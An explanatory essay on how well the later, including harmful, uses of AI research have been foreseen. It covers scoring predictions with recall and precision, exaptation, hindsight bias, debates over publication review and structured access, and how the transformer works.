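# How well the later uses of AI research have been predicted

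## What counts as foreseeing a use

People often use methods from artificial intelligence research for purposes the methods were not built for. The transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 for machine translation, now underlies models of proteins. Chemists design molecules with mathematics that became popular for generating images. Harmful uses arise the same way. A fraudster can take a program that imitates actors' voices for a film studio and use it to imitate a victim's relative. A *downstream use* is any later use of a research result by people other than its authors. A *cross-domain use* is a downstream use outside the field the authors were writing for.

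How well people predict the later uses of AI research matters to funders, who want to back work that will spread, and to anyone who thinks such research should pass a hazard check before publication. That check depends on somebody naming a harmful use before it exists. Researchers, reviewers and forecasters have written plenty about what they expected, so their predictions can be compared with what happened, though it is easy to make mistakes in scoring them.

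Someone who "saw it coming" may have predicted that a method would matter, that it would spread to other fields, or what it would be used for. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, a method can transform speech recognition without spreading to other fields, and a minor statistical trick can be used in twenty sciences. Knowing that a method will matter may be enough for a funder, but somebody checking for hazards needs to know the use in order to know what to guard against.

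### Scoring a prediction

Two of the measures, recall and precision, come from the study of search engines. UC Irvine's *Evaluation in IR* defines recall as the fraction of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision as the fraction of the documents found that are relevant. For predictions, *recall* is the share of the important later uses that someone named in advance, and *precision* is the share of the uses named in advance that came about. *Lead time* is the time between a prediction and the use it predicted.

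Take an invented case. In 2010 a group publishes a method for removing hiss from old sound recordings, and that year the authors and their colleagues suggest six uses for it. By 2020 the position is this:

| Use | Named in 2010? | Came about | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | yes | 2012 | yes |
| Hearing aids | yes | 2014 | yes |
| Police recordings | yes | 2015 | no |
| Film dubbing | yes | not by 2020 | – |
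| Music teaching | yes | not by 2020 | – |
| Birdsong surveys | yes | not by 2020 | – |
| Heart monitors | no | 2016 | yes |
| Earthquake detection | no | 2018 | yes |
| Faults in aircraft engines | no | 2019 | yes |

People had named two of the five important uses, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. Three of the six uses they named came about, so precision is 3/6, or 50%. The lead time was two years for telephone calls and four for hearing aids. All the correct guesses concern sound. Recall for the important uses outside audio (hearts, earthquakes, engines) is zero out of three, so we can miss a complete failure to predict uses in other fields if we look only at the overall figure.

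Recall and precision are informative only together. Someone who lists two hundred conceivable uses will include most of the important ones, but also many wrong guesses. Someone who names only telephone calls gets a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. The result also depends on whose predictions are counted. The more old papers and letters a historian searches, the more likely it is that one of them named the use, but that is little evidence that a reader at the time could have known which prediction to believe.

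Now suppose the 2010 paper had ended with the sentence "this method could be used in many fields". That prediction would have come true, so a generous scorer would give it a precision of one out of one and might credit it with all five important uses. Yet a hospital engineer or a seismologist who read it in 2010 would have learned nothing. The sentence lacks *specificity*, meaning how narrowly a prediction identifies the field, the task and perhaps the date of a use. (Statisticians use the word differently, for the share of negative cases that a test gets right.) A rough test of specificity is to ask what would have had to happen for the prediction to be false.

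Psychologists have studied the same trade-off in numerical estimates. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, give the example of a forecaster who expects next year's inflation to be between 2% and 20%. The forecaster will probably be right, but the range is too wide to help someone choose a mortgage. In an earlier experiment, they showed people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them that the true number was 159. About 90% preferred the narrow estimate, although it was wrong and the wide one was right. Scoring the estimates only on whether they were right would favor the wide one. Predictions of uses therefore need to be graded for specificity as well as correctness, and vague predictions should be counted separately so that they don't inflate recall.

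The percentage of correct predictions can be misleading when the predicted event is rare. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States. According to CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. But there were only 51 tornadoes, so forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that critics responded within six months. Recall and precision are more useful measures. Finley caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes (55% recall), and 28 of the 100 tornado warnings were right (28% precision).

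Most of the 96.6% accuracy comes from the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. For research, nobody can count the equivalent cases, which are the uses that no one predicted and that never happened. Recall and precision don't require that count, which is a good reason to prefer them here.

### Exaptation, and how to measure spread

The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, complained that their colleagues used "adaptation" both for features that natural selection had built for their present role and for features that merely happen to be useful now. They kept "adaptation" for the first kind. They called a feature an *exaptation* if it arose for some other role, or for none, and was later taken over for its current one. People now also use "exaptation" for the process of taking over.

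Feathers are their best-known example. On a common account, which they used as an illustration without vouching for it, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, then helped them catch insects, and only later were used for flight. Another example comes from Darwin. The unfused joints in a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have the same joints. This suggests that the joints did not evolve to ease birth.

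A method's present usefulness is no evidence of its original purpose, so a method that works well on proteins may not have been designed with them in mind. Gould and Vrba used the term *preaptation* for a potential exaptation that has not happened yet, such as the feathers on a running dinosaur. A forecaster of downstream uses is looking for preaptations, and has to recognize them before the later use appears. Borrowed features also usually change. Feathers evolved further once their owners could fly, and methods are reworked for new uses, so a scorer has to decide how much a method can change and still count as the one in the prediction.

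Calling a later use of research an exaptation leaves open whether anyone foresaw it. Gould and Vrba wrote of biology that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects", which is plausible because natural selection doesn't plan. But a researcher may well have a second use in mind, or notice one in the laboratory next door, so the claim shouldn't be applied to research without an argument.

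Can exaptation in science be measured? Ferreira, Reisz and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution*, tried to do it with citations. They took more than 450,000 articles from the journals of the American Physical Society and had an algorithm sort them into fields, by grouping articles that cite one another. For any given article they then asked which fields its citations came from. If p is the share of the citing articles that belong to a particular field, and N is the number of fields that cite the article at all, their normalised entropy is

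S = −(1/log N) × Σ p log p

where Σ means adding up over the fields. S is 0 when all the citations come from one field and 1 when they are spread evenly.

Their worked example is an article with nine citations, three from one field, two from another and four from a third. The shares are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9. With natural logarithms, the values of −p log p are about 0.366, 0.334 and 0.360, which add up to about 1.061. Dividing by log 3, about 1.099, gives S ≈ 0.966, so the citations are spread almost evenly across the three fields.

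Because N counts only the fields that cite the article, S has an odd property. An article with citations split evenly between two fields scores 1, and so does an article with citations split evenly among twenty. A companion measure, the effective number of fields, tells them apart. It is 1 divided by the sum of p². In the example the squares are 9/81, 4/81 and 16/81, the sum is 29/81, and the answer is 81/29, or about 2.79. (The printed formula has an exponent of −2 where it should have 2, and would give about 0.03. The 2.79 in the text is right.)

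The main example is an article that the physicist P. R. Wallace published in 1947 on the electrical behaviour of graphite. Graphite consists of stacked sheets of carbon atoms, and Wallace worked out the behaviour of a single sheet as a first step towards the whole stack. Single sheets, now called graphene, later became a research field of their own. Ferreira and colleagues count 613 citations to the article from the graphene field and 33 from the field it was written for, even though the older field is more than twice as large. They say Wallace never considered that a single sheet might exist by itself.

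This is a very clear case of an unforeseen use. But with those two numbers in the formulas, and any other fields left out, S is only about 0.29 and the effective number of fields about 1.1. The new field now accounts for so many of the citations that they look concentrated again. Ferreira and colleagues expected this, so they track the score year by year, looking for a rise when the new field arrives and a fall when it dominates.

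High scores can mislead in the other direction, because a paper can be cited across many fields without surprising anyone. Review articles, which survey what is known about a subject, score high and stay high. Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's 1943 review of random processes in physics and astronomy covered four topics and soon had an effective number of about four citing fields, roughly what a reader would have guessed from its table of contents. Surprise is a gap between what happened and what people expected, and citation counts don't measure expectations. The only way to find those is to read what people wrote at the time.

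Citations also miss any use outside the journals being counted, which probably includes all criminal use. Ferreira and colleagues looked at a 1950 article on spin echoes, expecting to see its importance for nuclear magnetic resonance, but found no such field in their data. They suspect that the people who use it publish elsewhere.

### Hindsight, famous successes and early scoring

People who read old predictions today know how things turned out, and it is hard to read as if they didn't. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), the psychologist Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. Some students judged how likely each outcome was from the description alone. Others first read that one of the four, chosen at random, had really happened.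 In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one group, students put the probability of a British victory at 57% if they had read that it happened and 34% if they had read no outcome.

The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" looked much more relevant to students who believed the British had won. This is worrying for anyone scoring old papers, because a reader who knows about protein models may see a prediction of them in a remark about "other kinds of sequence" that might otherwise look like padding.

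Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study with 890 participants that found the effect again, at 0.60 standard deviations, and two studies from 2024 and 2025 that did not. For a related experiment, in which people judged the results of scientific studies, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one successful replication, with an effect of 0.40. Still, precautions against the bias take little effort. A prediction should count only if it appears in a text dated before the use, and someone who doesn't know the outcome should write down which uses the text names.

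Memoirs and anniversary articles are poor substitutes for texts written at the time. The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that authors with more hindsight bias write more distorted accounts, and that reading a distorted account can increase the reader's own bias. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, a study of accidental discoveries, adds that nobody can check a scientist's later claim to have had a hunch. But texts from the time are incomplete too. Papers leave out dead ends, and grant proposals contain what applicants thought would win the money. Some people foresaw uses and kept quiet, so recall measured from documents understates what people privately expected. Still, only written predictions can help someone who has to decide whether to publish a result.

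Famous successes are a poor sample of research. Yaqub notes that many, perhaps most, research efforts achieve nothing noteworthy. He also notes that the sociologist Robert Merton, whose archive supplied many of the stories, suspected that some were exaggerated or apocryphal. Ferreira and colleagues drew their examples almost entirely from the 200 most cited articles in their data. It is reasonable to use such a sample to show that a pattern exists, but not to estimate how common it is.

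Suppose that 1,000 methods appear in a year and 20 of them spread to other fields. A historian looks up those 20 and finds that reviewers had predicted the spread of 18, a recall of 90%, which looks like remarkable foresight. But if the reviewers had also predicted that 400 of the other 980 would spread, their precision was 18 out of 418, or about 4%. A historian who studies only the 20 will never find the 400. Such a study lacks the *base rate*, which is how common something is in the whole population before one examines any particular case. Researchers have begun to measure base rates of unexpected results in medical research.

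The date of scoring matters too. According to Yaqub, Teflon was a by-product of a search for a new refrigerant, and it was too expensive to be useful until the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas. Its better-known uses, in cooking pans, pacemakers and spacesuits, took decades to emerge. Depending on the year, a scorer could have classed it as a failure, a military material or a well-known product.

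The hiss-removal method shows how this affects the scores. At the end of 2013 only the telephone use existed, so recall was 100% (one of one) and precision was 17% (one of six). By 2020 the same predictions had 40% recall and 50% precision. For a fixed list of predictions, precision can only rise over time, while recall drops whenever an important use appears that nobody named. A prediction that gives a date can be scored on that date, but one without a date has to stay open until the use appears, so it is a mistake to call it wrong after three years. Many of the AI methods whose later uses people most want to explain are less than ten years old, so any recall figure for them is provisional and will probably fall.

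## Three views on whether uses can be foreseen

If people turn out to have predicted few of the important later uses of research, it may be because nobody could have predicted them or because nobody tried very hard. Some writers think foresight is impossible and conclude that governments should leave researchers alone. Others think authors and reviewers would find many harmful uses if they had to look. A third group expects little from foresight at the time of publication and would rather control access to a technology and how people use it.

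### Uses cannot be foreseen, so research should be left free

In January 1945 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi appeared with Bertrand Russell on the *Brains Trust*, a BBC programme on which well-known people answered questions. One question was about the possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Polanyi recalled in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that neither of them could think of any, although the theory was forty years old. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing its energy in accordance with E = mc².

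Polanyi admitted that he and Russell might have done better. But he argued that Einstein could not have taken the bomb into account when he began work on relativity, because the bomb also depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that had not yet been made. In Polanyi's view, science advances by steps that nobody can predict, and its practical benefits are a by-product of those steps, which makes the benefits "doubly unpredictable".

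He was arguing against a movement in Britain to steer research towards public welfare. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", he wrote. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle, which helpers will finish fastest if they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond to the pieces the others place. If a director gives all the orders, the group can do no better than the director could alone. Scientists watch one another's progress by reading published results, and a planner would have to know what the finished picture looks like to direct them.

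The relativity story is weaker evidence than it first seems. In January 1945 thousands of people were secretly building the bomb, and the physicists among them could have answered the question immediately. Russell and Polanyi were distinguished, but they were outsiders to that work. Nobody could have named the use in 1905, but specialists had known about it for years by 1945, so the answer depended on whom the BBC asked and when. Polanyi's argument also sets aside industrial and government laboratories, where scientists do work towards a chosen purpose, and companies now do much of the research in AI. He also accepted that a society can stop a line of research. A hazard reviewer needs only that power and a way of knowing which research to stop, and his argument casts doubt on the second.

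In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg tried to explain why people fail to foresee uses even for inventions that already work. One of his examples is the laser. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on it because light waves had never been important in communications. Lasers later transformed the telephone network. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first one to use lasers and glass fibres, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000.

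The lawyers' mistake is understandable. A laser was no use for telephone calls without a good glass fibre to carry the light, and the fibres of the early 1960s weren't good enough. The lawyers would have had to foresee a second invention and its combination with the first. Even an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry didn't discuss fibre optics. Rosenberg makes the general point that the impact of one invention often depends on another, which may not exist yet.

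He argues that uses are also hard to foresee because new technologies are usually crude at first, and their uses depend on improvements that are hard to imagine. Inventors are also often trying to solve a narrow problem, as with the steam engine, which began as a pump for flooded mines. He thinks "ignorance" is often a better word than "uncertainty" for the position of people judging a new technology. Someone betting on a horse is uncertain but has some idea of the odds, whereas the people who first judged the laser had no useful odds. So he advises governments to support many lines of research rather than commit early to one big project.

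The history of radio supports this argument but also provides the best reply to it. The inventor Guglielmo Marconi expected shipping companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages. He didn't think of broadcasting. But David Sarnoff, whom Rosenberg describes as an uneducated Russian immigrant, imagined news and music reaching every household, and later led the company that made it happen. At the time, though, it would have been hard to know which of them to believe. Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal", and most of his stories are about failures of foresight, so we can't use them to estimate how often people succeed.

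The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman take a more radical view in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the steps that lead to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble it, so someone who keeps only what looks like progress will throw away the steps that were needed. One of their examples comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have "offspring". Stanley ended up with a picture of a car descended from one that looked like an alien's face, which nobody trying to breed a car would have picked.

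Lehman also co-wrote *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), which applies similar reasoning to AI research. AI researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are standard tests with scores. Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks have been very useful, but that they drive out ideas whose value will only appear later, in some other role. Such an idea has to survive until someone finds that role, and neural networks almost didn't. Around 2000, a rival method called the support vector machine seemed to do better on benchmarks, and most researchers moved to it. Neural networks recovered once researchers had larger datasets and graphics chips, which engineers had designed to draw images on screens. Lotfi and colleagues propose remedies that include long-term funding and protected places to publish work that can't be compared on a benchmark.

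They write that the path from machine translation to protein models "was not planned, and could not have been". It is easy to accept that nobody planned it, but saying that nobody could have is a much stronger claim, because somebody may still have foreseen a use that nobody planned. The argument about stepping stones is also about distant, ambitious goals, while a harmful use can be a very short step from a system that already works.

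Even if the uses of research are unpredictable, undirected research isn't necessarily the best way to find them. Yaqub sorted his collection of accidental discoveries into four types, and in two of them the researchers had been pursuing a definite target. Charles Goodyear had been looking for heat-resistant rubber for a decade when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. Eduard Buchner wanted to extract proteins for immunization, but discovered that sugar can ferment without whole living cells. Yaqub concludes that such accidents don't necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research.

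The philosopher Alfred Nordmann was worried about people who speculate on the ethics of future technology, especially nanotechnology and human "enhancement". *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a fault in their reasoning. They begin a sentence with a remote possibility ("if we could ever stop people ageing...") and end it with something that needs our attention now ("...then it would be like murder to withhold the treatment"). They then treat the possibility as if it were real, and so make anyone who doubts today's research on ageing look like an accomplice to murder.

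This takes attention away from present problems, and "ethical concern is a scarce resource". While ethicists discussed machines that might read minds, surgeons were already implanting brain electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods, and this got less attention than it deserved. Nordmann still wants ethicists to examine what new research promises and assumes today, and to ask whether the promises are credible. He is complaining, in effect, that speculation has very low precision and that every false alarm uses up attention.

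In *Ethics, speculation, and values*, Roache (2008) replied that banning speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. She thinks ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, which may not be the most current or most likely issue. On that view, a large enough harm can deserve attention even if it is improbable. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked.

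One of Nordmann's own examples now weakens his case. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objected that this asked us to think about the consequences of "something that remains incredible". Twenty years later, that possibility no longer seems incredible. If people had considered only what seemed credible in 2007, they would have ignored it. One mistake doesn't refute his general complaint, since many of the other futures he mocked are still remote, but it shows that judging credibility is itself a kind of forecasting.

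### Harmful uses can be foreseen by people who are made to look

Computer scientists routinely predict the benefits of their work in papers and grant proposals, but rarely the harms. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), an essay that first appeared in 2018, proposed that peer reviewers, the researchers who advise on whether to publish a paper or fund a proposal, should require a discussion of both. A paper about generating realistic video would have to discuss the effects on privacy and democratic debate, and one about a new blockchain system would have to discuss how much electricity it uses. Researchers would need to support what they wrote with evidence, and could suggest policies or further research to reduce the harm.

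Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish a paper whose likely effect was harmful overall. They wanted reviewers to be much harder on grant proposals, because the public pays for that research, and universities to count it against researchers if they kept choosing harmful projects.

They expected authors to object that nobody can predict all the uses of a technology. They answered that authors already accept this uncertainty when they promise benefits, so they can hardly use it as an excuse to avoid discussing harms. They also thought that people could predict "a significant portion" of uses with reasonable certainty. For example, they wrote that it had been obvious for years that self-driving cars could severely disrupt the job market. They cited the comedian Kumail Nanjiani, who had complained that people at technology companies showed him "scary" inventions without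 having considered the drawbacks at all, and reasoned that if a comedian could think of the drawbacks, computer scientists could too.

The point about double standards is good, but the examples are less convincing because they are vague. "Self-driving cars could disrupt the job market" gives no date or size for the disruption. Hecht and colleagues also suggested that, as a starting rule, authors should have to discuss harms that have already had significant media coverage. This rule is useful because it covers well-known problems that authors might keep quiet about, but it leaves out harms that nobody has reported yet. Hecht and colleagues foresaw that some authors would paste in standard paragraphs, and thought even that would be an improvement. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began asking for impact statements in 2020, so there is now a record of what authors write when a statement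 is required.

The evidence is mixed on whether researchers fail to look ahead to harmful uses of their work. *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* reports earlier work in which many computer scientists saw the value of anticipating the dangers of their research but tended to deal with them only in hindsight. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) finds it "astounding how unquestioningly" researchers had published big advances in making fake video. But it also notes that many research groups had not released their code, including the one behind Face2Face, a system that changes the expressions on a person's face in a video. Some groups may have withheld code for commercial reasons rather than because they foresaw misuse, but the record is still less one-sided than "unquestioningly" suggests.

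*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) offers a classification that can help people decide which harms to look for. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom writes that people easily overlook these hazards because they are subtler than physical dangers. The classification separates dangerous details, such as the blueprint of a weapon (a *data hazard*), from a dangerous general idea (an *idea hazard*). It also includes the *attention hazard*, where the information is already public and the danger comes from pointing it out. An author who leaves out the technical details has dealt with the data hazard, but the idea hazard remains because readers still learn that the thing can be done.

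*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) adapts this approach to AI systems that create or alter sound, images, video and text. It adds the *product hazard*, finished software that someone can use for harm without any expertise. It then uses the example of voice cloning to examine what has to happen between the publication of a technique and its regular use by criminals.

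First, criminals have to notice the technique and believe it will help them, which is more likely if they already do something similar, such as editing recordings. Then they have to get it working. This is easy if there is a ready-made program, and easier still if they already run telephone scams that could use a better voice without other changes. In the United States it was also easy to make a call appear to come from a relative's number. Finally, the scam has to pay well enough, at a low enough risk, for them to carry on.

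Nearly all of these are questions about the present. An investigator can find out how telephone fraud works today without imagining a new kind of society, so Nordmann's complaint about speculation mostly doesn't apply to this method. But criminals were already using synthetic voices for financial crimes when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, so their voice-cloning example doesn't test whether the method can predict a new misuse.

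They were frank about the difficulties. The most serious for anyone who reviews papers is what they call the *composition problem*, in which two pieces of research that each look harmless can combine to allow serious misuse. This applies Rosenberg's argument about lasers and glass fibres to harm. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time may have no way to foresee the misuse. Another difficulty is attention hazards. A public warning about voice cloning may give fraudsters the idea, but without public concern telephone companies may have little reason to build defences.

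Correctly foreseeing a harmful use doesn't settle whether to publish, because the people who defend against misuse read papers too. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain that the answer depends partly on whether attackers would have discovered the information anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. Publication gives the most help to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it themselves. The answer also depends on whether defenders already knew about the danger, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to put in place.

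Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to withhold a result should not consider whether another group will soon publish it. Researchers often say that withholding is pointless for this reason, but if every group reasons in the same way, everything gets published. Each group should instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

The question had become urgent in February 2019, when the company OpenAI decided not to publish the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote text. It chose a *staged release*, publishing the model in steps with time between them to watch for misuse. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually make it public after giving the manufacturer time to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the argument carries over. They compare several kinds of weakness, three of which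 appear here:

| Weakness | What a defence involves | How it reaches people |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates |
| A flaw in locks that share a master key | Giving up the master-key system | By hand, building by building |
| People's trust in a familiar voice | Screening calls, or teaching people to doubt what they hear | Telephone companies or the public have to change their habits |

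Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The "vulnerability" they exploited was that people recognize each other by voice, a useful ability that nobody wants to abolish. Software might detect a fake voice, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag real people.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with a potential for misuse will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on a comparison of how the fields work, not on a count of cases. They leave out all the other benefits of publishing, so a result could fail their test and still be worth publishing. Their framework can also only be used to weigh misuses that somebody has already thought of.

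### Foresight improves with use, so control belongs at release and afterwards

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is new, society can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which considered dust from unsealed roads the most serious problem with the motor car. Dust was a real problem that the authorities could deal with, but nobody on the commission could have made a convincing case against the car based on its effects on cities fifty years later.

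Collingridge wanted decision-makers to assume that they would be wrong, rather than count on better forecasting. He advised them to prefer options they could easily reverse, watch for signs of error, and avoid becoming dependent on a single technology. A decision made this way can be sound even if the forecast behind it was wrong.

The dilemma is less absolute than it sounds, because knowledge and dependence both grow gradually. There may be a period when people know enough to act and can still do so without too much difficulty. People who want to control AI systems at release are, in effect, trying to lengthen that period.

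Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the 2020 framework, described a way to do this in *Structured Access* (2022). A developer who publishes a trained model lets anyone copy it, and can't take it back. Under *structured access*, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and other people use it by sending requests. The developer can watch for misuse, limit what people do and shut out those who break the rules. If an unexpected harmful use appears, the developer can change the rules that day, so failing to foresee it matters much less. Shevlane and Dafoe had noted in the 2020 framework that the ideas in a paper, the code and the trained model help different people. An author could therefore publish the ideas and keep control of the model.

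Developers who work this way also learn things that no reviewer could have told them. After releasing its later model GPT-3 in this form, OpenAI found that misuse often differed from what it had feared.

But structured access works only while the developer has the only copy. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this problem the *access ratchet*: access to a technology can spread but can't generally be undone. They also argue that a technique isn't necessarily safe because nobody has misused it yet, since it could be at any point on the path from publication to regular misuse. Face2Face had existed for three years without becoming an easy product, which made harmful use much less likely, but a single convenient program could have changed that. Evidence of harm may therefore come only after access has spread. Structured access also has no equivalent for ideas, because an author can't monitor what people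 do with a paper once they have read it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the defences outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that a request often doesn't contain enough information for a model to determine whether it is harmful. The same email may be honest marketing or the start of a fraud, depending on who receives it and where the link leads. An email filter can better distinguish the two. They want governments to build *resilience*, the capacity of a society to limit harm and recover from it, including harm from uses that nobody predicted. They also expect AI to spread through the economy slowly because organizations take a long time to change how they work, which should leave time to adapt.

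Resilience is attractive because it requires little forecasting. A bank that always calls customers back on a known number before moving a large sum has some protection against cloned voices, human impersonators, and probably whatever fraudsters try next. It has this protection even if nobody at the bank has read a paper on speech synthesis.

There are two strong objections. The first is that resilience depends on mistakes being survivable. A society can improve its defences after each of a thousand frauds, but it can't learn that way from a single catastrophe that kills a large part of the population. For the worst biological hazards, even a poor forecast before publication might be more useful than an excellent investigation afterwards. The second is that criminals may adopt AI faster than ordinary organizations do. A hospital may need years to adopt a new system because it has to train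 staff and satisfy regulators, while a criminal doesn't have to do either. The slow spread of AI through ordinary organizations could even help attackers if those organizations are also slow to adopt defences.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

**Do the people closest to the work see its uses?** Hecht and colleagues rely at least partly on authors to foresee harms, since authors would be the ones writing about them. The history of computing gives some reason to doubt that they can. In 1956 the computing pioneer Howard Aiken said that if a machine designed to solve differential equations also suited a department store that wanted to print its bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". Polanyi's account of how scientists judge each other's work may explain such mistakes.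 In his account, scientists can usually assess their own speciality and the areas next to it, but know little about the rest. If the same is true of uses, authors should predict uses in neighbouring fields fairly well and uses several fields away badly.

**Are harms easier to see than benefits?** There is a good argument that they are. Fraud, spying and sabotage are old aims, so a reviewer can start with the aim and ask whether a new method would help. Many benefits are harder to guess because they satisfy wants that people didn't know they had. But it is also easy to imagine harms that never happen. Joel Mokyr, commenting on Rosenberg's paper, recalled that many people in the mid-twentieth century had feared governments with total technological control over their citizens, which had not come about by the 1990s. He thought earlier generations had plenty of imagination but mostly imagined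 the wrong things. Reviewers could therefore foresee most of the harms that happen, even if very few of the harms they predict ever do.

**Can institutions or forecasters do better than individual researchers?** A committee can bring together people from many fields, which ought to help it foresee cross-domain uses, but its mistakes can also carry great authority. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged aircraft gas turbines impractical because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for existing engines. According to Rosenberg, the British were running one within a year that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. He thinks markets cope better with this sort of ignorance because people who disagree can each back their own hunch. Sarnoff, for example, didn't have to persuade a panel. Markets are little help to a hazard reviewer,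 however, who has to approve or reject a particular paper. Forecasters with a good track record, or AI models trained on far more papers than any person could read, might do better than either authors or committees, and researchers can test this directly.

**Does review catch enough to justify the work and delays it causes?** In an invented example, 10 of the 10,000 papers published in a year could enable serious harm, and reviewers flag 300 papers, including 6 of those 10. Recall is 60%, but precision is only 2%, so researchers have to delay or defend 294 harmless papers. That may not be worthwhile if the harm is embarrassing fake videos, but it could be very worthwhile if the harm is a pandemic. The benefit also depends on what happens after a paper is flagged. If attackers would have found out about 3 of the 6 anyway, holding back all 6 denies them only 3, and the 4 papers that the reviewers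 missed are already public.

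## Transformers, diffusion models and learning from human feedback

Transformers, diffusion models and learning from human feedback are three methods behind today's AI. They allow a first test of whether authors foresee nearby uses of their work and miss distant ones. All three are now used far beyond the experiments in the original papers, and the reviewers' comments on most of those papers are public.

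### The transformer

Before 2017 most neural translation programs used *recurrent* networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. Such a network can't start on a word until it has finished the one before, so extra processors don't speed up training much. Information about the first word of a long sentence also has to survive dozens of updates before it can affect how the network processes the last word.

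Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of the running summary. In their design, the transformer, each word can draw on every other word directly, through a calculation called *attention*. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers. It compares the word's *query* with the *key* of every other word to decide how relevant that word is, and then collects the other words' *values* in proportion to their relevance. As a formula:

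Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", comparing the query for "it" with the keys for "trophy" and "suitcase" might give scores of 16 and 8. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries, so √d is 8 and the scores shrink to 2 and 1. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Ignoring the other words, the result is that the network represents "it" as 73% trophy and 27% suitcase. Without the division by 8, "trophy" would get 99.97%, and a network with percentages that extreme learns badly because small adjustments hardly change them.

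The largest Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. It beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than two points on BLEU, a standard translation score.

Nothing in the transformer's calculation is specific to words, so the same network works on any data that can be cut into pieces, with each piece turned into numbers. The pieces might be squares of a photograph, amino acids in a protein or symbols in a computer program. Attention doesn't even depend on the order of its inputs, and Vaswani and colleagues had to add sine and cosine waves to mark each word's position. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of pieces. A 50-word sentence needs 2,500, while a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, needs about 9.4 million if each number is a piece.

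Vaswani and colleagues concluded their paper with plans to apply the transformer to "images, audio and video". They also identified the main obstacle, the size of these inputs, and planned to address it by restricting which pieces of the input the transformer compares. They had also tested the transformer on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It scored 92.7 with little tuning, when the best parser scored 93.3. This was good evidence that it would be useful for other language tasks.

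The researchers were partly predicting their own work, and they could make that part come true themselves. In the same month, several of them posted *One Model to Learn Them All*, about a single network for pictures, speech and translation, and in 2018 several published a transformer that generated images. But other people soon followed, with a transformer for speech recognition in 2018 and others for small photographs and for video by 2019.

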